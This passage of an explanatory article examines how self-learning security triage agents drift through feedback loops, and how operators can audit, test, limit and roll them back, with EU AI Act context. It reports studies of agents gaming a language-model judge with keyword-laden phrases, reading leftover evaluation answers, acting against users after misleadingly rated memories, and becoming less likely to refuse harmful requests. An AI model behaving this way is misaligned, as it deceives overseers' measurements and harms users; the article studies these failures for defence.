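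The researchers also assume that nobody has tampered with the alerts, the labels or the results of the agent's searches, and they don't consider attackers who study the rulebook for blind spots. The first assumption is especially doubtful for phishing, because attackers write the emails that the system learns from. An attacker could send many harmless emails with some unusual feature, wait for analysts to dismiss them, and then use the same feature in a real attack.

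When a deployed rulebook gets out of date, REFINE writes a new one from recent cases instead of combining them with old cases. Sampled checks after deployment can prompt this. In the researchers' example, a sign of attack once required escalation, but the same alert became safe to dismiss after the company blocked that threat at the edge of its network. Old cases would lead the agent to keep escalating it.

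Using recent cases also keeps the rulebook short. REFINE's rulebooks were about 4,100 to 7,600 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read), while ACE's playbooks were 18,000 to 58,000. A person can realistically read and correct the shorter text. But the gate no longer tests for attacks absent from the latest period.

The experiments covered only one round of learning, from labels that analysts had supplied. In use, the new learning set comes from the latest record of dispositions, which may include cases that the agent closed and nobody reviewed. If one of those cases was a real attack, the gate would preserve the mistake, because a new rulebook that escalates a similar attack would be scored as less accurate, while one that closes it would break no rule.

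### Copying mistakes from memory

Agents that store individual cases can repeat an error more directly. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's answer also tended to resemble the stored answer, a tendency they call experience-following. This helps when the stored answer was right, but when it was wrong, the agent is likely to repeat it and may add the new wrong answer to memory.

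The tests covered an agent that answers questions about medical records, one that plans a car's path, and one that detects attacks on a network of internet-connected devices. The network agent had to identify which of 34 types of attack a sample of traffic showed. It started with 100 past cases in memory and looked up three similar ones for each of 1,200 samples.

| What goes into memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
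|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every case | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Cases a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Cases with a correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are shares of correct or successful answers. Storing every case clearly hurt the driving agent. To check whether copied errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues retrieved the same examples but with correct answers in place of the stored ones. The agent did better at once, and the gap widened as it stored more cases.

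Storing everything made almost no difference to the network agent, which got about three fewer samples right out of 1,200. The one security task in the study therefore gives little support to the usual warning about copied errors. The effect may have been small because the agent looked up three cases at a time or because the traffic samples were less alike, but Xiong and colleagues don't establish the reason.

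The network agent lost much more accuracy when poor ratings determined which cases were deleted from its memory. Xiong and colleagues deleted cases that the agent had used several times if the resulting answers had a low average rating. When the ratings were based on the correct answers, accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model supplied the ratings, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%, well below that of the agent that had stored nothing new. The model had too little knowledge of the task, and its ratings sometimes led to the deletion of useful cases. Security teams that use a language model to choose which cases to delete from an agent's memory could have the same problem, because they seldom have the correct answers for closed alerts.

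Deleting a bad rule may not remove its effects. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule can shape what an agent does, leave a record of that behaviour, and return when the agent later draws lessons from the record. They compared agents that stored the rules they wrote with agents that used each rule once and threw it away, keeping only records of what had happened. Throwing rules away worked better in all four comparisons:

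| Task and model | Rules thrown away | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, Llama-4-Scout | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Shopping, Llama-4-Scout | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Household tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Shopping, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 54.0% | 47.3% |

The evidence that errors return in new rules is weaker. Wang and colleagues labeled a rule as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they had used it. In most settings, rules with a suspect ancestor were more often suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may look up some rules mainly for hard tasks, which would make both those rules and their descendants seem bad. Wang and colleagues call the finding descriptive and don't claim it shows a cause.

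REFINE partly follows their advice, because it drafts each new rulebook from recent alerts instead of editing the old one. But the dispositions of those alerts also record past behaviour. If the agent made them while following a bad rule, the next draft could contain the same rule.

### Bad habits from good ratings

An agent may also copy a past action because someone rated it highly. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it misevolution when an agent's self-improvement goes wrong in unintended ways. They gave seven language models a memory of past actions and the feedback on each, followed by a new request. The 40 test cases covered sales, customer service, medicine and finance.

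Without the memory, no model gave a response the researchers judged unsafe. With it, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, choosing what had earned good ratings. In one case, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the percentages show how easily a misleading history influences a model but don't measure how often such histories arise.

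They also let a customer-service agent build its own history over 100 simulated conversations, testing it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. This was one simulation with a small test, but it suggests that a single highly rated mistake can be enough to make an agent less safe.

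A triage agent could learn a similar lesson if an employee praised it for quickly unlocking an account, but these experiments didn't test that or any other security alert. The sudden change also matters for monitoring, because an agent with a memory may look fine at one check and fail badly at the next. By contrast, Shao and colleagues saw a gradual decline in models that trained on their own data. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates how slow decline adds up: an agent that loses 1% of its compliance with safety rules at each update would lose 40% after 50 updates.

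Learning from past cases can make an agent less careful, even when every case was harmless and handled well. In Shao and colleagues' study, a coding agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarising what worked. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before those rounds and 54.4% afterwards, with its new notes in view.

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in all seven models they tested on web and household tasks. GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful browser requests before it gathered experience and 51% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%, so the added length didn't cause the increase. They attribute the increase to the content of the experience, which is mostly advice on how to complete tasks.

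Adding past refusals to the memory reduced the harm, but the agent then refused more harmless requests. An enforcement agent's log might be skewed the other way. In the running example, nearly all daily decisions are dismissals, so a memory filled from the log would contain mostly examples of closing alerts. Such a memory could plausibly make the agent more likely to close the next alert, but Zhao and colleagues' experiments concern harmful requests, which call for a different kind of decision.

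Biased feedback can make agents that learn from past cases less safe. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a memory that mixed good and misleading entries, then ran three rounds of related tasks. In some runs, a simulated user criticised safe but inconvenient answers and praised risky shortcuts. On tasks involving software tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved unsafely in 84.3% of third-round cases without this feedback and in 94.0% with it. Most of the unsafe behaviour came from the misleading entries, since the unsafe share was already about 75% in the first round. A security team could easily get similar feedback, because employees complain about blocked logins and rarely thank the team for blocking them.

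Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently helps somewhat. When Shao and colleagues did this, the unsafe share in the ratings experiment fell from an average of 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Both results were still far worse than without any memory.

### Gaming a judge without new weights

A language model can also game a score while it revises its own text. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) describes a setup in which one model writes an answer, a second scores it, and the first revises it to raise the score. In-context reward hacking occurs when the scores keep rising while the quality, as people judge it, stays the same or falls.

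Reward hacking was weaker with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, which suggests that more capable models may be less prone to it. It was also more likely when the writer and judge models had the same context, and for GPT-3.5 it diminished when their contexts differed. A triage agent that criticises its own verdict usually does so using the same evidence, so it resembles the riskier, shared-context arrangement.

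*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case that more closely resembles rulebook learning. A program was rewriting an agent's instructions, without changing any weights, to improve the scores that a language-model judge gave to the agent's reasons. The judge gave higher scores to reasons containing certain keywords, so the program told the agent to wrap every reason in standard phrases full of them. No rule forbade this edit, and the scores went up although the phrases added no meaning.

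The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the sample of 15 directories its developers used to adjust it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. REFINE's gate avoids this weakness by relying on analysts' dispositions instead of a model's judgments. An operator with few dispositions may be tempted to have a language model supply the rest, but the rulebook would then be fitted to that model's judgments.

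In early runs of the same project, the agents could also read files left over from previous evaluations, including the answers. Security teams could easily make the same mistake when they test a new rulebook on old alerts, because triage agents commonly search past cases for evidence. Unless the team hides the old verdicts, the agent can look up the one it is supposed to reach.

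## How to measure and restrain the loop

The cheapest repair is to stop keeping the agent's verdict and the truth in the same field of the log. When the agent closes an alert, the log should say that the agent closed it, and the finding should stay "unknown" until somebody investigates. A complete entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent's decision | Closed by version 12 on 3 March |
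| Chance of an audit | 1% |
| Why someone examined it | Random audit |
| Later finding | Real threat, recorded on 5 March |
| Source of the finding | Analyst who had not seen the agent's verdict |

The source of a finding matters because, as Bono's phishing trial showed, analysts who have seen the agent wrongly clear an attack are more likely to miss it themselves. An operator who knows which analysts saw the agent's verdict can give their confirmations less weight or leave them out of retraining.

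New findings should be recorded alongside the old verdict instead of replacing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar design for agents that write software. The system keeps a permanent record that nobody edits and builds the agent's memory from it. If the memory is flawed, the operator can rebuild it from the record, but overwriting the record itself would lose the original observations. The agent shouldn't have permission to edit findings either.

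Training software usually expects a label for every example, but an operator can leave out incidents with unknown outcomes instead of labelling them "harmless". The payments company Stripe left out the payments it had blocked, as Michael Manapat explains in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud detection. The company also held back the most recent 60 days of data, because cardholders can take weeks to dispute a charge. A triage agent that ignored every unreviewed closure would lose nearly all its harmless examples, but random audits can supply properly checked ones.

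### Auditing closed alerts at random

A random audit reviews alerts selected with a known probability, whether or not the agent found them suspicious. In the running example, the agent closes 9,882 alerts a day, two of which are real attacks. Auditing 1% of the closed alerts takes about 99 reviews a day. Each missed attack has a 1% chance of being selected, so the audit finds one every 50 days on average.

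The operator should count that one attack as 100. More generally, each audited case gets a weight equal to the inverse of its chance of selection. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that alert *i* is audited, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if it was a real threat and 0 if it was harmless, the estimated number of missed threats is

$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}$$

A missed threat with a 1% chance of selection adds 100 to the estimate if the audit picks it and nothing otherwise. On average it adds 0.01 × 100 = 1, as it should. The same is true for any other probability, because *p<sub>i</sub>* × 1/*p<sub>i</sub>* is always 1. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true number of missed threats among the closed alerts. This requires every closed alert to have some chance of selection and the log to contain the true probabilities.

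An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one period. Over 50 days, the agent in the example catches 900 threats and misses 100. The audit has a 37% chance of finding none of the missed threats, a 37% chance of finding one and an 18% chance of finding two. The operator would then estimate recall at 100%, 90% or 82%, respectively, for the same agent.

An audit that finds no missed attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. After 150 days without finding one, the operator could be 95% confident only that the agent misses no more than about two attacks a day, and this agent does miss about two a day. Manapat suggests measuring uncertainty by redrawing the sample at random about 1,000 times and seeing how much the results vary. That works for Stripe's millions of payments, but if the audit found no missed attacks, every redrawn sample will also contain none, and the estimated uncertainty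 will be zero.

The 1% audit is much better at catching a large drop in detection. Suppose a retrained version misses 15 of the 20 daily threats. The audit would find one of these missed threats about every seven days, and the chance of finding at least three within 50 days would be about 98%. For the original agent, that chance would be only about 8%. An operator could therefore treat three missed threats found within 50 days as a reason to withdraw a version.

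Ninety-nine reviews a day is a lot of extra work, since this agent escalates only about 118 alerts a day. At the 8 to 13 events an hour that Palo Alto Networks considers reasonable, the audit would take an analyst between 8 and 12 hours a day. Many teams will refuse, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected fraud investigators to ignore requests of this kind. Mixing the audited alerts into the ordinary queue without the agent's verdict may help, because analysts are less likely to skim them if they can't tell them from escalations.

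Reviewers' mistakes are the other difficulty. If an auditor wrongly calls one harmless alert in 1,000 a threat, the audit will produce about one false find every ten days and one real find every 50. Each false find also counts as 100 missed attacks, so the estimate rises from two missed attacks a day to about 12. A second analyst should therefore check every apparent missed attack, which adds almost no work because there are so few.

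### Looking harder at doubtful cases

An audit can find more missed attacks for the same effort if it concentrates on alerts that the agent was unsure about. Suppose the agent, or a second model, marks the most doubtful tenth of closed alerts, and 80% of the missed attacks fall in that tenth. Each plan in this invented example takes 99 reviews a day:

| Plan | Doubtful tenth audited | Other alerts audited | Average wait for a find | Typical error over 100 days (true total 200) |
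|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 1% | 50 days | 141 |
| Moderate | 4% | 1 in 150 | 15 days | 99 |
| Steep | 8% | 1 in 450 | 8 days | 141 |

The steep plan finds missed attacks about six times as often as the uniform one, which is useful if the operator wants examples to learn from. But its estimate of the total is no better, because a missed attack among the other alerts carries a weight of 450 and the estimate jumps whenever the audit finds one.

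When Stripe first tracked its model's precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures fluctuated sharply. Manapat explains that a payment with a one-in-10,000 chance of release carries a weight of 10,000, so one such payment entering or leaving the window could change the result enormously.

The larger risk is that the agent assigns high confidence to its decisions on the attacks it misses. If all of those attacks lay outside the doubtful tenth, the uniform plan would still find one every 50 days, but the moderate plan would take 75 days and the steep plan 225. Rivas and colleagues saw this overconfidence in their network detector, which marked too few cases as uncertain. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even when the measure of doubt is useless, but only if the audit keeps sampling high-confidence cases. A minimum sampling rate for every alert, say half the uniform rate,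 is a sensible precaution.

### Releasing a few blocked actions

Audits of closed alerts say nothing about blocks. To learn what blocking hides, an operator has to let some blocked actions go ahead.

Stripe did this with payments. Its model scored each payment from 0 to 100, and Manapat uses a policy of blocking those above 50 as his example. In the simplest version of the method, the system releases 5% of the payments it would have blocked, chosen at random, and each released payment counts as 20. He illustrates this with invented figures for a million payments:

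| Score | Payments | Outcomes known | Fraud among the known | Estimated fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

The model's precision is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Its recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, the same data would give a recall of only 29%. Getting these figures requires letting 4,000 frauds through.

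Manapat therefore recommends releasing more payments near the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain, and very few with a score of 100. The company can set a monthly budget for losses from the fraud it lets through, such as $10,000, and spend it on the payments that provide the most information. It can also use the same weighted data from released payments to test a different threshold or any number of new models, without a separate live trial for each.

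Stripe also used the weights in training. Manapat describes a model that performed significantly worse when the company retrained it a year later with the same method and the same amount of data. He attributes the drop mainly to the earlier model, whose blocks had changed the data, though he says fraudsters also adapt. In an abstract for an earlier version of the talk, he warns that a new model becomes biased towards the frauds that the old one let through. According to another Stripe talk, listed by PyData, new models would "forget" how to detect the kind of fraud that was being blocked. These are the company's own accounts, without published measurements, but they come from a working system that faced the loop.

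It is unclear whether Stripe still does this, since *How we built it*, its later description of the system, doesn't mention random release. The post says that the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. At those rates, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate even if it caught every fraud. Stripe must somehow judge blocked payments to know the 0.1% figure, but the post doesn't explain how.

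*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) tested the same idea on hospital cases where the researchers knew every outcome. They trained models on Stanford patient records to predict the results of three common blood tests. The models were meant to alert doctors when a result was so predictable that the test was unnecessary. If a doctor skips the test, nobody learns whether the prediction was right, so the model can be judged only on the harder cases.

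Corbin and colleagues simulated this on 10,000 orders from 2020 for each test. They withheld a random share of the alerts, so that those tests went ahead, and weighted each result by the inverse of the chance of withholding. The models' score for ranking abnormal results above normal ones was up to 20% too low when calculated only from the tests that still took place. The weighted estimate matched the true score at every setting they tried, although it became less stable as they withheld fewer alerts. No doctor saw the alerts, so the study didn't test how doctors would respond to them.

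Doctors sometimes override an alert and order the test anyway, but Corbin and colleagues treated the results of those tests as missing. A doctor may override an alert because of something that isn't in the records, so nobody knows the true chance of seeing such a result. Successful appeals against an enforcement agent have the same problem. The operator should correct the labels on the appealed cases but shouldn't count those cases among the random releases.

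The study also shows that a feedback loop can make a good system look bad. If an agent blocks all the obvious attacks, only the doubtful ones remain, and an operator who scores the agent on those could replace it with a worse one.

Random release is riskier in security than in payments, where the loss is roughly the price of the goods. An operator might release a suspicious bulk email with its links disabled, or allow an unusual login if it passes an extra identity check, but should not release suspected ransomware. Because ransomware blocks have no chance of release, weighting cannot be used to estimate how many were mistaken, and the operator needs analysts or an isolated test machine to judge them.

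Attackers can also retry. Someone who makes 100 login attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of release, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Manapat handled fraudsters who try a card ten times in a row by releasing or blocking the whole session together. He did this because the statistics assume independent events, but it also keeps attackers from improving their odds by retrying. For logins, the system would make one random draw for each account or suspected attacker and apply the result to every later attempt.

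Finally, if a released attack goes unnoticed, the log will record the block as a mistake. Someone has to watch each released case closely for long enough to tell whether it was an attack.

### Testing an update before it goes live

Audited cases can also go into a test set that the operator keeps out of the agent's training data, written rules, memory and search tools. The operator scores every new version of the agent on this set. This check is stronger than REFINE's recall gate, which tested each rulebook on alerts used to write it.

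However, test sets go out of date. A test set from 2013 and 2014 would have hidden most of the decay in Haque and colleagues' malware detector. After a policy change, the worse agent can even score higher on an old test set. If the company has since banned personal laptops, a version that still allows them will match more of the old labels.

The operator can add recent cases to the test set every month, keep old attacks that might return, and report scores by the age of the case. When the set changes, the operator has to run both the old and the new version of the agent on it, or their scores won't be comparable. Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable, because some of the versions that score best on it do so by chance. A second set that the operator uses only for the final decision gives some protection against this.

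Researchers have paid little attention to how long test results stay valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems by their main concern. They found 105 on behaviour and only 14 on validity over time. The count doesn't measure the quality of the research, but it suggests that operators will find little guidance on how often to renew a test set.

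Planted incidents give faster feedback on missed attacks than an audit does. If testers launch 30 simulated attacks in a month and the agent catches 27, its measured recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence range of about 74% to 98%. Planted incidents can also include attacks that never raise an alert, which an audit of closed alerts would miss. But the result applies only to the kinds of attack that testers thought of. If planted incidents enter the training data, the agent may learn the testers' habits, such as a favourite tool or working hours, which would raise recall on planted attacks but not on real ones. The log should mark planted incidents in a field that the agent can't read, and retraining should exclude them.

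To compare two versions, the operator can run both on the same alerts, with only the old one allowed to act. This is more informative than comparing two overall scores, as Jarmak points out for coding agents. Suppose that, out of 300 known threats, the old version catches 270 and the new one 279. A gain of nine could easily be luck if each version had faced a different set of 300. On the same 300, it depends on what lies behind the gain:

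| Threats only the new version caught | Threats only the old version caught | Net gain | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 | about 1% |
| 25 | 16 | 9 | about 20% |

In the second row, the new version also misses 16 threats that the company used to catch, and an operator should review them before deploying it.

On live alerts, the analysts need to examine only the cases where the versions disagree, perhaps 50 out of 10,000. This won't reveal attacks that both versions dismiss, which is a serious gap when one version learned from the other's log, so some of the random audit should cover alerts that both would close. A silent comparison also can't show how attackers and employees will react once the new version starts to act. To find out, the operator has to run the new version on a small part of the network first and keep the old one running elsewhere.

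### When a language model is the judge

Analysts' time is scarce, so many operators will ask a language model to judge the agent's verdicts. The judge can drift too. If its supplier updates the model, or someone rewrites its instructions, the agent's score may rise or fall even though the agent hasn't changed. Operators can test for this by keeping a few hundred old verdicts with the agent's reasoning and having the judge score them again every month. Because the verdicts stay the same, a change in their scores means that the judge has changed.

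A judge can also give consistent verdicts that are wrong. The operator should compare its verdicts with human labels before relying on it, but the raw agreement rate is misleading when almost every case is harmless. In the running example, a judge that approved every closure would be right 99.98% of the time.

Jarmak illustrates a better measure, Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Two graders look at 100 cases. Both pass 85 and both fail 5, and each of them also fails 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90% of cases. But each passes 90% overall, so two graders who passed cases at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they cover:

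$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so graders who agree on 90% of cases can still have only a moderate kappa. If both graders pass everything, they agree completely but kappa is undefined, and there is no evidence that either can recognise a failure.

The comparison also needs enough mistakes for the judge to find. In another of Jarmak's examples, 2% of cases are defective, so a sample of 100 would contain about two. Missing one would lower the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak instead samples 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective cases, then reweights the results to match the real proportions. For a triage agent, the defective cases could be known attacks with an invented all-clear, like the ones Bono planted.

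Neither test helps much against errors that the judge shares with the agent, which are likely if both run on the same model. It is safer to use the judge to choose which closures people audit more heavily. A bad judge then wastes reviewers' time, but the inverse weights keep its errors out of the estimate.

### Limiting and undoing the damage

Some bad updates will pass every test, so the agent's permissions also matter. An agent might move an email to quarantine without asking but need a person's approval to delete it. For coding agents, Jarmak advises widening authority one class of action at a time and treating each class separately. Under that approach, a good record of quarantining emails wouldn't justify letting a security agent erase disks. A reviewer's rejection must also block the action. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection while the system remains free to go ahead.

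Human approval provides less protection when the reviewer tends to agree with the agent. An hourly limit on the agent's actions applies whether or not anyone is paying attention. An agent that may suspend 50 accounts an hour would need 100 hours to lock out a company of 5,000 people, and somebody would notice long before then. The limit would also slow the response to a real outbreak, and an attacker could use it up by provoking suspensions of unimportant accounts. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger a call to a person who can raise it.

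If an update goes wrong, the operator needs to go back to the previous version. Restoring the agent's weights, rules and memory is easy, but the faulty version's decisions remain in the log. In the running example, a faulty version would close nearly 99,000 alerts in ten days, and retraining on those entries could teach the same fault again. Wang and colleagues described a similar problem in agents with memories, where a deleted rule can return through the records of what it caused. An operator who has logged which version made each decision can exclude the affected entries from retraining or send them for review. Reopening accounts, releasing emails and correcting any labels that other companies have copied are separate jobs.

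Backups can fail along with the system they protect. Jarmak discusses an incident in which an agent could reach both a database and its recovery data, and notes that a warning in the agent's instructions does not remove that access. Operators should therefore store earlier versions of an enforcement agent, and a copy of its log, where the agent has no permission to write. The previous version may also have become outdated since it was replaced. Running it alongside the new one for a few weeks, without letting it act, would at least show whether it still works.

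### What the law requires

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) covers these loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence the data it works from later. If such a loop still arises, they must take suitable steps to counter it. The provision doesn't prescribe random audits or any other method.

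The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act don't yet apply to these systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, which includes critical infrastructure. For systems covered by existing product-safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

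Even then, the duty probably won't apply to most security agents. *Recital 55*, part of the Act's explanatory text on ai-act-law.eu, states that components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to its draft guidelines, applies this to a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intrusions. The system isn't high-risk because it serves only cybersecurity, alerts staff, and operates separately from the equipment that controls the physical grid. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald also interprets the draft as clearly distinguishing safety components from cybersecurity components.

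The line is less clear for an agent that acts on its own. An agent that could disconnect a grid controller wouldn't fit the Commission's example, because it would do more than alert staff and would no longer be separate from the physical grid. The Commission's treatment of grid software is already hard to follow. A system that detects anomalies is high-risk if it supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown, but not if it flags them for a human operator to check. Much may depend on how the provider describes the product, because the 2026 regulation ties a safety function to the purpose the provider intends.

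Systems placed on the market before the new dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly. It is uncertain whether routine retraining of an agent would ever count as such a change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale. According to the Act's explanatory text, in the AI Act Explorer, this monitoring is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template.

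Mirto and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI-enabled medical devices. In these plans, manufacturers describe in advance which changes they expect to make and how they will test them. A security team could write a similar plan for its agent, including which test result would make the team restore the previous version.

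American guidance that applies to security agents is voluntary. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in use and plan for appeals, overrides and recovery. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, lists data drift as one of three main data risks, along with insecure data supply chains and maliciously altered data.
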